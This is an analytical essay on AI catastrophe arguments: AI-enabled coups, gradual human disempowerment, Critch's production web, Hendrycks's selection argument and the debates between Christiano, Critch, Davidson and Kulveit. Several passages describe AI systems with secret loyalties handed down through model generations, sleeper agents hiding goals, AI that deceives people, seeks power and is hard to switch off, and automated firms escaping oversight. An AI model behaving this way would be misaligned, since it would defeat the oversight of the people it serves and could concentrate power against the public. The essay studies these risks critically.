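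Researchers working on the problem don't claim to have solved it. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) that the companies' combined safety methods could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects the problem to change abruptly as models surpass human intelligence, when experience with weaker systems would be least useful. Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. Their uncertainty is a good reason not to count on fixes arriving in time, but we can't infer from it how likely a takeover is.

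### How obedient AI could let a few people seize power

In the other kind of harm, the AI is aligned in the narrow sense that it does what its operator intends. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy running. Because all of these people can refuse, a ruler has to win or keep their cooperation, which spreads some power through society.

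Suppose a president orders a thousand soldiers to arrest the members of parliament. The president must persuade or frighten many people at once. Any of them could warn the public, and each has to guess whether the others will obey. If the thousand are robots running copies of one model, their response depends on how somebody trained that model, perhaps years earlier, and the president no longer has to persuade soldiers on the day. Officials who would have delayed an illegal order can't do so if AI has replaced them, and a general strike has little effect if AI can do the strikers' work. The new ruler could later replace the coup's supporters with AI too.

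Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so a coup wouldn't require an entirely automated army. But the report assumes AI far more capable than today's, able to surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy and to control robots that can replace soldiers. It describes three ways such AI could make coups easier.

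The first is open loyalty to one leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a rival country leads an army to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. They are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots obey illegal orders. This ambiguity is part of the official design, so nobody has to hide it.

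AI systems could also have secret loyalties. An AI loyal to a company's chief executive could pass that loyalty on to the AI systems it designs, and they could do the same, until one of their successors was running military equipment. Forethought considers leaders inside AI companies the greatest risk, above all if they have already replaced the employees who might have noticed. Researchers have demonstrated "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, but this falls far short of demonstrating a secret loyalty that survives several generations of models and military testing.

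Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Even if governments and armies had automated nothing, these people could use it to design weapons, break into military systems or find weak points in a constitution. Hadshar notes in her profile of power concentration for 80,000 Hours that the Manhattan Project had to recruit a workforce that peaked at 130,000 people. Forethought calculates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of AI workers, if AI becomes as computationally efficient as the human brain. The owners could also use such a workforce to plant secret loyalties, or to plan how to get openly loyal systems into the army.

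Forethought worries most about a coup in the country that leads in AI, currently the United States, because very rapid AI progress could let that country dominate the rest of the world. The coup's leaders might then stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems keep pursuing their goals.

### Would scrutiny prevent a coup?

The argument that loyal machines could enable a coup depends on institutions putting AI into positions where human refusal now matters, on terms that let a few people control it. One objection is that everybody can see this danger. Armies are cautious about autonomous weapons, legislatures would ask whom a robot soldier obeys, and there would be strong pressure to make such systems follow the law. Hadshar acknowledges that mature democracies almost never have coups.

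Forethought argues that leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient AI long before they consider seizing power, though it accepts that AI won't be slavishly loyal by default and that there will be significant scrutiny. In another of its scenarios, engineers want an AI to refuse unethical instructions as well as illegal ones, but managers persuade the company that this would hurt productivity. The AI later follows a legal instruction that makes a coup possible. Tests might also miss secret loyalties, particularly if the company is technically far ahead of the bodies that inspect it.

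The reply is convincing about how scrutiny could fail, but it consists of invented scenarios, which can't show how often it would fail. The record of stable democracies is only partly reassuring, because a coup in any of them needed human soldiers. Hadshar also describes forces that could keep power more evenly spread. Competition might give ordinary customers access to very capable models, and a company's lead might disappear if AI progress slowed and others caught up. These forces would mainly help against exclusive access, and would do less about a government that openly trains its army to put the president first.

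### Why both explanations are agent-centered

An agent-centered account includes harm from the people who direct AI systems, so it covers a coup with human culprits. The counterfactual test also supports an agent-centered reading of both cases. The takeover would not happen if the score-seeking AI had different aims, and the coup would not happen if the robot soldiers refused illegal orders or the president never gave any. The test is less clear for the president than for the robots, since another ambitious person might use the same opportunity later.

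The two dangers can also combine. Forethought points out that a coup leader might unknowingly rely on misaligned AI that only pretended to be loyal. The coup could succeed for a while, until the AI systems took power for themselves.

Competition makes both dangers worse, but it is not the source of either. Bengio and colleagues expect more accidents when developers feel pressure to be less cautious. Cohen thinks the known ways to remove an AI system's incentive to seize control seem to unavoidably make it less capable, so a developer who used them could fall behind. Christiano considers it particularly dangerous if the United States concludes that development is unsafe after an adversary has already obtained important AI technology. Armies face a similar choice when a rival automates first. Even without rivals, though, a developer could reward the wrong behavior or a president could want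 soldiers who never refuse orders.

Competition also helps protect against coups. Forethought considers the risk significantly higher if only one project is developing the most advanced AI, because its leaders would have capabilities that nobody else could match.

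## How could competition and institutional drift cause the same harm without a culprit?

Forethought's coup scenarios need someone who wants power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) also starts from the fact that rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers, but it describes how people could lose influence without anyone intending it. In this account, organizations replace people with AI one job and one decision at a time, usually to save money or keep up with a rival. The AI systems don't have to seek power or become suddenly more capable.

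The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
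4. Where a system already rewards harmful behavior, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the others.
6. If they all drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The paper uses "alignment" for both institutions and AI systems, to mean how far they give people what they want. An economy can be fairly well aligned in this sense without being just.

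Most of the argument depends on the second step. Voting, buying and striking are explicit control, because people use them on purpose. Implicit control comes from being needed. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated even when no election is near. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit control because nobody has ever seen a society without it, which also makes the claim hard to test.

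### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product, and workers' pay has stayed near 60% of it for more than a century. People are therefore both the main customers and the main suppliers. Someone buying a coffee depends on farmers, shippers and baristas who have never met her. They serve her because she can pay, usually with money she earned by working.

She also has some explicit control, since she can boycott a company, join a strike or refuse to work in an industry she considers harmful. If AI does her job, she can no longer strike, and a company loses little revenue when people with little money boycott it. Companies also have less reason to find out what she wants, because people like her hold a smaller share of the money.

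Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to replace workers with AI for ordinary business reasons. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Employers must also follow minimum-wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions for their staff, and few comparable rules apply to AI. Expectations could speed up the change, because if students believe AI will soon do accounting, fewer will train as accountants, and companies will have even more reason to buy the AI.

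All of this assumes that AI will replace workers rather than move them into new jobs. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still decided what to calculate. The authors expect AI to do both, but past automation can't confirm that forecast.

Wages may give little warning. In a simplified scenario based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. But they also modeled a case in which wages fall sharply and later recover because some tasks still require people.

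### The state

Citizens control a state explicitly through elections, public consultations and lawsuits, and implicitly because the state needs their taxes, military service and everyday compliance. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers.

The imagined country's government had already stopped depending on workers' taxes. With automated surveillance and weapons, it would also need fewer police and soldiers, and might be able to stop unrest before it began. Courts and ministries could rely on AI to draft and interpret laws, until citizens needed AI to understand those laws.

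Governments would have reason to adopt these systems if they feared a rival state might do so first. AI can also process more information than a human civil service at a lower long-term cost. If the government can control them, AI officials won't build a power base or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. A ruler who buys AI because it won't refuse orders resembles the president in Forethought's scenarios, but here nobody has to give an illegal order. Elections could continue on schedule while politicians asked an AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones meant.

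### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, for beliefs, values, practices, art and media. They treat ideas as competing with one another as they spread from person to person. Until now, every idea has needed people to carry it. This has limited the damage a harmful idea could do, because communities it ruined tended to be outcompeted by others and stop passing it on. People also steer culture deliberately, by teaching, criticizing and deciding what to publish.

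AI can write and recommend cultural material, and AI systems increasingly exchange it with each other, so some ideas could spread because they suit machines. The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behavior in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. The harm was small, and companies now usually adjust their products to prevent such behavior, so explicit control still worked in this case.

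Culture could also change faster. Social media companies already test which posts hold people's attention, and AI could run such tests on a much larger scale. People took years to learn to distrust spam email, and they might have less time to learn to distrust persuasive chatbots.

The authors acknowledge that the argument is harder to apply to culture than to the economy or the state, because culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. If people who grew up with AI companions prefer them to human friends, that could be drift or simply a change of taste, and asking people what they prefer wouldn't settle which.

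### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live as well as before or better, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | People live on investments or state payments while most production serves AI operations | Machines outbid people for land, energy and materials, so necessities become unaffordable |
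| **State** | Crime falls and services improve, but voters and politicians no longer make the real decisions | The state treats human input as a risk, under laws people can't understand |
| **Culture** | Human art flourishes at the margins of a mostly AI-made culture | AI systems spread ideas that harm people and no longer need people to carry them |

The paper compares the relative case to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped their artists make more elaborate traditional work and share it more widely, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

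A simple calculation shows how the relative kind could turn into the absolute kind. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while the share of it that people control falls from all of it to a fifth. People then have twice as much as before. But the AI-run businesses that control the rest also want land and electricity, and if their demand quadruples the prices, people can afford only half as much of both as they could at the start, a loss that cheap entertainment wouldn't make up for.

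Whether this happens depends on what is scarce and who owns it. People who kept their land would gain from the higher price. The paper describes how absolute disempowerment could occur but doesn't show that relative disempowerment must lead to it.

### Why drift in one institution spreads to others

Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection that institutions check one another by arguing that the influence between them can do harm as easily as good. The state can tax and regulate an economy that stops serving people, and a critical culture can push back if the state fails. But the tobacco industry also spent decades using its profits to influence both governments and public attitudes.

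Using one institution to repair another can also weaken the one doing the repair. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone with payments funded by taxes on AI companies. The payments address lost wages, but citizens now depend on the state for food and rent, and they have lost their economic leverage over it because it no longer depends on them for revenue. Similarly, a government that regulates AI-made culture to protect people gains more power over what they read.

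The tobacco example also shows the limits of this reply, because governments did eventually restrict smoking. If influence between institutions is neutral, it can spread repairs as well as damage. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that the same incentives push on all the institutions at once. Without needing to coordinate, AI companies lobby against some regulation to protect future profits, states compete for economic and military advantage, and some people who have close relationships with AI systems try to reduce the stigma around those relationships.

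### Critch's agent-agnostic processes

Andrew Critch, who has also worked as a research fellow at MIRI, made a related argument four years earlier in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever person or machine carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and if one person wanders off, the others continue and the straggler catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than one member to skip dinner.

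He applies this to an imagined "production web". Companies buy software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mostly with one another, faster than banks and regulators can follow. People get cheap goods and have trouble proving any harm in court. By the time people realize that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

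Critch then changes the details. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and keep up with the companies, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries loosen their rules to attract business and their economies boom, so stricter countries either follow or lose importance. The ending is the same each time. He attributes this to competitive pressure, which he describes as a control loop, something like a thermostat, that favors faster production and eliminates slower producers, including people.

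This is another reason to expect the same outcome from many starting points. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, says it applies when roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, explain events better than particular firms do. An investigator would look at monopolies, unions and regulation before any one company's decisions.

But the robustness comes from the way Critch wrote the stories. Governments fall behind in all of them, and he says it doesn't matter how or when, only that it happens. A version in which they kept up would end differently. He also points to research showing that industries have sometimes raced to improve standards, and he doesn't consider all such processes bad. In the stories, the companies' true objectives are opaque products of training, which leaves open whether better-aligned AI would have been enough to prevent the harm.

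Critch considers the agent-centered and systemic accounts compatible. The production web's victims could say that many agents destroyed humanity together, or that competitive pressure did. He compares these to a chemist's and a biologist's descriptions of the same body. The agent-centered account suggests giving every agent a strong preference for human survival, while the systemic account suggests reducing competitive pressure. He thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary.

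### Hendrycks's selection argument

Critch's control loop rewards companies for producing more. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, asks what kind of AI would spread under that pressure. Natural selection doesn't require genes. It needs three conditions, which biologists call the Lewontin conditions:

- **Variation** means that individuals differ. Companies and armies will adapt AI systems to different tasks and give them different limits.
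- **Retention** means that each new version resembles earlier ones. Developers reuse code, data and designs, and copy successful competitors.
- **Differential fitness** means that some variants spread more than others. Customers buy more copies of some AI systems than of others.

Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The two systems behave alike most of the time, but the second has more options, so on Hendrycks's account it will do better whenever breaking the law is profitable. Other companies then copy the second company's approach. Companies also stop checking their AI's work after months without a mistake, and later give it vaguer goals, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

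Hendrycks calls the resulting systems selfish, meaning that their behavior spreads their own information at others' expense. They need no selfish intentions. A system that people find inconvenient to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a broad survey with one section based largely on his paper, applies the word even to AI that helps build more intelligent AI systems that people find harder to understand. Using "selfish" this broadly makes the claim that AI will be selfish more likely to be true, but also less alarming.

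Unlike the other systemic arguments, this one holds that competition produces dangerous agents. These AI systems deceive people and seek power, much like those in the takeover argument, but bad training need not be the cause. Even if some developers build perfectly considerate AI, others will build less considerate systems that sell better.

The three conditions imply that some traits will spread, but not which ones. In Hendrycks's own example of selection outside biology, the Chrome web browser displaced Internet Explorer because it was faster and more secure, which was good for users. If customers, insurers and courts punish AI systems that lie, honest systems will spread by the same process. He replies that people can't reliably select against deception they fail to detect, and that safer systems may perform worse. He also argues that competition has already made AI less transparent. Engineers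 could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but they can't read a modern neural network that way. This history supports his claim that buyers will give up transparency for performance, but it is much weaker evidence that they will end up with AI that works against them.

### Drago and Laine's intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) focus on the people and organizations that would own the AI. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because those people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. Once AI does the work, educating or employing people no longer brings a return.

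They compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that lives on oil revenue needs enough roads and workers to get the oil to port, but it gains little from better schools. The authors expect AI to have a stronger effect, because it can replace those workers too and doesn't run out. A government that expects its oil to run out has a reason to develop other industries.

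Jobs that some people say will always need a human are also at risk. For example, a state that gains nothing from an educated population has less reason to pay for schools, so teachers could lose their jobs without any machine replacing them, even if parents always want human teachers.

The comparison with oil gives the systemic account real-country examples, which it otherwise lacks. Drago and Laine quote research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on two countries, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had a single autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period.

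Resource revenue therefore doesn't determine how a ruler treats people. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers want above all to stay in power, so they spend on welfare according to the threats they see. If AI also protects rulers from revolt, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, future rulers might have less reason to spend on welfare.

Norway did better still, with an oil fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, but it was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already quite democratic escaped the effect. This is encouraging for established democracies, but Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil and still needs people to run its ministries and army, so it doesn't show what happens when a state hardly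 needs people at all.

Their example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is less convincing. They contrast its $24 trillion in untapped minerals with its extreme poverty, but minerals produce no income until they are mined, and the World Bank passage they quote points to war, instability and authoritarian rule.

Drago and Laine also suggest watching the sources of government revenue for signs of the curse. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. If rich countries come to depend on a few AI companies as heavily as Saudi Arabia depends on oil, their governments will have weaker reasons to invest in citizens. On the Limitless Podcast, Drago described the curse as a set of incentives and said the powerful wouldn't necessarily stop caring about ordinary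 people.

### Does everyone lose, or only most people?

Kulveit and colleagues predict that humanity as a whole could lose influence. They note that other writers worry more about a small group gaining power, and ask readers to consider that it might pass to AI systems instead. In Critch's stories everyone dies, including the board members who nominally run the companies. Hendrycks expects people to become a second-class species, and thinks that if countries race to hand power to AI, the winners will be the AI systems rather than any government or company.

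Drago and Laine predict the disempowerment of "the vast majority of humanity". In their milder scenario, everyone is comfortable but nobody without capital can rise. In a worse one, a permanent aristocracy of AI trillionaires has nearly unchecked power, and in the worst, humans go extinct. They expect people to control the powerful organizations "at least for a while".

Their argument is about more than inequality. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that later became part of the series, includes a note correcting readers who thought inequality was its only concern. According to the note, the main concerns are humanity's collective position, its ability to act and its chances of changing society.

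If everyone loses from this outcome, even the owners of AI companies have a reason to support limits meant to prevent it, although each may hope that a competitor will accept them first. If a few people win, they have a motive to resist limits and the money to do it.

The two predictions could also describe successive stages. An owner who insists on understanding and approving the company's decisions may lose business to one who lets AI decide. Over time, the surviving owners would be those who exercised the least control. They might still collect the profits, so this doesn't show that the owners lose too. This outcome depends on the cost of oversight, and a small model shows how much.

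### A model of firms that drop oversight

Suppose that firms with little human oversight produce 10% of an economy's output, firms with close oversight produce the other 90%, and no firm changes its oversight policy. Each year, the output of the low-oversight firms grows 5% relative to that of the others. If the closely supervised firms grow by 2%, the low-oversight firms grow by about 7.1%.

The ratio of low-oversight to high-oversight output starts at 1 to 9 and grows by 5% a year. The two groups produce equal output after about 45 years, because 1.05^45 is about 9. With a 20% advantage, this takes about 12 years.

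| Year | Low-oversight share with a 5% advantage | With a 20% advantage | With no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 15% | 41% | 10% |
| 20 | 23% | 81% | 10% |
| 30 | 32% | 96% | 10% |
| 45 | 50% | over 99% | 10% |

These growth rates are invented, and Hendrycks gives none. The model is a simple case of the Price equation, which he cites as the general mathematical description of selection. If *s* is the low-oversight share and *g* is its advantage, the share rises each year by *gs*(1 − *s*) / (1 + *gs*). At a 5% advantage, it rises by less than half a percentage point in the first year, which would be easy to miss, and by more than one point a year as the share nears one half.

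Replacing one actor makes little difference. If a new chief executive restores close supervision at a low-oversight firm that produces 1% of output, the low-oversight share starts at 9% instead of 10%. With a 20% advantage, that share still reaches half of output after 12.7 years, a delay of about eight months.

Removing the advantage has a much larger effect. A tax on unsupervised AI, a rule that makes firms liable for its mistakes, or customers who prefer supervised companies could each do this. If the measure cancels the advantage, low-oversight firms' share of output stays at 10% indefinitely. If it makes supervised firms grow 5% faster, that share falls to 5% in about 15 years. Cutting the advantage from 20% to 5% delays the point at which low-oversight firms reach half of output from year 12 to year 45. Because canceling the advantage only holds the share steady, a government that waits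 until that point would have to penalize these firms to bring their share back down, and by then they would have much more money to spend on lobbying.

The advantage might also be small or negative from the start. Supervision prevents expensive mistakes, so a firm that drops it could lose more in accidents and lawsuits than it saves in salaries. But the model also leaves out imitation, and the change would come sooner if supervised firms copied their faster-growing competitors.

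The measure also has to cover enough of the world. If low-oversight firms start at 10% of output with a 20% advantage in each of two identical countries, and only one country cancels the advantage, these firms still reach half of the countries' combined output, after about 15.5 years instead of 12. By then the country without the measure has an economy 2.6 times as large as its neighbor's, so the neighbor's government would be under heavy pressure to drop the measure.

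## Would the danger remain if every AI system did what its operator wanted?

In the model of firms that drop oversight, people supervise a shrinking share of output, but the model doesn't specify what the unsupervised AI does. If the AI runs a firm exactly as the owner would want, the owner keeps the profits and no longer has to supervise. Critics of the systemic account therefore ask how people could lose influence to AI systems that do what they want.

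Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, addressed this question in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He agreed with Kulveit and colleagues that AI could end most people's wages and weaken a government's reasons to look after them, but he doubted that everyone would lose influence. He argued that people would still own the capital, and that the leaders of governments and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and would be few enough to reach an agreement. He thought it more likely that a few people would end up with most of the power.

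Davidson guessed that the disempowerment of all humans even if alignment is solved was about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He offered no calculation and described the post as rough notes from a couple of days' thinking. One of Kulveit's co-authors objected that a risk can be smaller than that of a coup and still be worth working on. Davidson agreed and qualified his summary.

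### Who would own the machines?

Davidson argued that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to the people who own it. They wouldn't need to be clever investors, because AI could invest for them. Even if AI systems did earn wages, anyone could copy them, and the resulting competition might push their pay down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them nothing to save. A government could also tax AI systems' earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people.

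Suppose people own all of an economy's capital, all of it grows at the same rate, and AI managers serve the owners perfectly. A century later people still direct 100% of the capital, however few decisions they make themselves. Now suppose that each year the managers take 2% of the capital people still direct and use it for ends the owners would reject, and that this diverted capital grows as fast as the rest. After *t* years people direct 0.98^*t* of the total, which falls to half after about 34 years.

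| Diverted each year | Human-directed share after 10 years | After 34 years | After 100 years | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% | Never |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 693 years |
| 2% | 82% | 50% | 13% | 34 years |
| 10% | 35% | 3% | under 0.01% | 7 years |

These rates are invented. The growth rate doesn't affect the shares, but it greatly affects how people live. If all capital grows 10% a year, the stock will be about 26 times larger after 34 years. People would then direct half of it, or about 13 times as much as they started with, so their disempowerment would be relative.

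The human-directed share can therefore fall only if the managers serve something other than the owners, or if the owners lose their capital in some other way. Kulveit and his co-author David Duvenaud have suggested several other ways owners could lose it.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud's main historical comparison was with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet they largely missed out on an enormous new source of wealth. As far as Duvenaud understood, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) had already made the same comparison. Millidge accepted that people might live well on income from capital alone, but he didn't expect this to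 happen by default in a competitive AI economy.

In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit cited Millidge's post to explain why it is hard to own a slice of everything while technology is transforming the economy. An index fund holds companies listed on the stock market today, and the new wealth may go to others. Duvenaud pointed out that ordinary people who expected AI to be the next big thing had no direct way to buy shares in Anthropic or xAI. Both companies were private when he spoke, though nobody had planned to exclude ordinary people.

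A commenter on Davidson's post answered that the same rules would keep most AI systems from investing, so the exclusion gives AI no advantage over people. It favors the people who are allowed to invest over everyone else. The comparison with the aristocracy has a similar weakness. It shows that the owners of one era's capital can lose their position without being robbed, but other people, such as factory owners, overtook the landowners. The stronger claim would need a case in which the gains went to nobody.

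Another objection, from a commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, was that the aristocrats were never a single class with a shared interest in keeping others out of power. What was good for one of them could weaken the rest. A landowner who invested in a canal, for example, might have done very well. This makes the aristocrats' decline look less harmful, but it is also a reason to doubt that today's owners would act together to defend human control when some of them could profit from giving it up.

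Owners also need somebody to enforce their claims. Kulveit argued that property rights and taxes both depend on the state, so people would rely on it more once they had no wages. Davidson asked why, since people already depend on the state to protect their income. Someone replied on Kulveit's behalf that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. This shows that losing savings would be much harder to recover from without wages, though not that anyone will take them.

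Duvenaud expects the claims of a few humans to look weaker as the machine economy grows hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's. A government might see a family's acre of land as a selfish use of space that could support millions of digital minds. He compared this to property taxes, which already push some older people out of houses larger than they need. But he told 80,000 Hours that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not keep collecting at least a small rent forever.

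Spending could also reduce people's share of wealth, though more slowly. People have to eat, and a machine that reinvests everything will grow its wealth faster than a person who doesn't. Paul Christiano considered this in 2021 while debating Andrew Critch's story of the production web, and estimated that the effect was tiny. He calculated that if the average investor saves 99% of income and one person saves 95%, that person's share of the world's wealth falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved, the share falls even less, to 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 69% of what it was, so the person would be almost 7,000 times richer.

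All of this is about people as a group, and it doesn't show that a worker who owns nothing would be secure. Suppose wages make up 60% of an economy's income, and the richest tenth of people receive 30% of the wages and 90% of the income from capital. They get 54% of all income. If AI then reduces wages to zero and ownership stays the same, they get 90%. Humans still receive all the income, so measuring their combined share would show no disempowerment.

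Davidson regards this kind of concentration as a real danger. He suggested that a government could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the yearly return. Everyone would then have a lasting income without the state having to redistribute money each year. The scheme would have to start while the government still wanted to help people who no longer worked, and it would depend on the state to enforce everyone's property rights afterward.

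### Aligned to whom?

The disagreement about alignment predates Kulveit's paper. On March 31, 2021, Critch published his stories about automated companies that trade with one another until people can't survive. Christiano replied that these companies looked misaligned in the ordinary way. He argued that a company whose AI really served its shareholders could automate everything, produce as efficiently as its rivals and pay the proceeds to the shareholders. He asked why it would stop benefiting them, and why a loyal AI chief executive wouldn't tell the board that the companies were heading for disaster.

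Critch answered that the board had told the AI chief executive to act without them. In his version, the AI at first meets the board regularly to check that it is still doing what they want, but the directors decide that the meetings slow the company down. The AI may warn them that without the meetings its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement.

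Critch called this AI highly aligned because it follows the board's instructions. Christiano called it misaligned because it keeps its users satisfied with each decision while drifting further from what they really want. He considered this a central example of what alignment research should prevent.

Part of this dispute is about what "alignment" means. If it means doing what an operator intends, it covers both of the directors' aims, keeping up with their competitors and staying alive, even though they stated only the first in their instruction. The two men also disagreed about what researchers should work on. Christiano thought that cheap, reliable alignment would remove most of the conflict between speed and control. Critch thought that technology companies already had strong reasons to make AI do what they want, so an additional researcher would be more useful working on how companies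 and countries could reach agreements.

Critch also warned against treating a nearly aligned system as perfectly aligned. He noted that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but 0.9999 multiplied the same way is almost zero. The 2% diversion in the ownership example also compounds like this. Both results depend on nobody correcting the errors as they build up.

Kulveit answers Christiano's question differently, saying that AI will mostly serve institutions. In his exchange with Davidson, he asked whom a government's AI would be aligned to. He expects it to serve the state in general, in which case officials would approve whatever it proposed and no human would have much real power. If it served the president personally, he argued, the republic would be turning into a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would fight that.

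Kulveit's example was the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs for the king in about the 13th century. Early kings had a lot of say in setting those customs and could spend the money. The present king can do neither, although the office still carries his title. Kulveit added that people who nominally run large institutions are often closer to being their servants.

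A commenter on Davidson's post objected that English kings didn't lose power through quiet drift. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, and opponents later overthrew James II. After these events and the French Revolution, British kings gave up most of their remaining power because they could see that they might otherwise be overthrown or killed. On this reading, the history looks more like a takeover, with some surrenders. The tax office is still a fair example of a title that remained after the power behind it was gone. But power again passed from some people to others, so the history doesn't show how all people could lose it.

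Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see the danger and change the AI's goals, and why an AI aligned to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a similar case when Kulveit's paper came out. He accepted that the world would be in trouble if every AI served something like a nonprofit's mission statement. But he expected shareholders, directors and officials to refuse to install an AI that answered to a mission instead of to them, because the loss of power would be obvious. He thought ordinary selfishness would lead them to protect themselves without needing to coordinate with anyone.

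Kulveit replied that Greenblatt was assuming more individual control than even powerful people have today. A prime minister or chief executive gets status and money from an institution and serves its interests in return, often without noticing. This plausibly describes how leaders behave, but it is less convincing as a prediction that they will let an institution remove them altogether, because the arrangement he describes lasts only while the leader also benefits.

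Ordinary people would have less protection, because the AI they are allowed to use may not fully serve their interests. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that everybody agrees AI shouldn't help terrorists build bombs, but that a government would probably also not let AI organize an effective protest against it. Officials might keep fully obedient systems for themselves while everyone else gets "the hobbled civilian versions." Somebody would still be in charge in that case, so the argument supports Davidson's prediction of rule by a few better than it supports the claim that everyone loses.

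### Could leaders who see the danger stop it?

Davidson found it hard to see concretely how Trump, Xi and the heads of AI companies would all lose power if their AI told them the truth. There are only a few leading countries and companies, governments can regulate companies, and the leaders would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a single encounter.

The two-developer game shows why repetition helps. A developer that races against a careful rival gets 4 points instead of 3. But if they play again every year and the rival responds by racing from then on, the first developer gets 1 point instead of 3 in each later year. Staying careful is therefore worthwhile if the developer values each year's points at least a third as much as the previous year's.

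This doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two developers who already expect each other to race will still race. Each must also be able to see what the other has done. Most importantly, there has to be another round, because if racing once could give one side a permanent lead, the other would have no later chance to punish it.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the 2021 debate on Christiano's side, thought a handful of governments could force a slowdown if their AI advisers told them that everyone, including the leaders, would otherwise die. The largest powers could sacrifice a lot and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. They had also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. He thought AI that tried to help its user and didn't lie would remove most of the risk, although he accepted that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks.

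Critch was less hopeful, because he thought the danger might never be clear enough to bring the leaders together. He personally estimated at least a 10% chance of a race this century in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humanity dies out, compared with about 3% for a takeover of the world by a single power or system. Suppose a business subculture in one country begins to care more about efficiency than about people. It makes the country slightly more productive each year, and no single change is alarming. By the time a rival country feels threatened, the first country's leaders are too weak to restrain the subculture, so the rival encourages one of its own.

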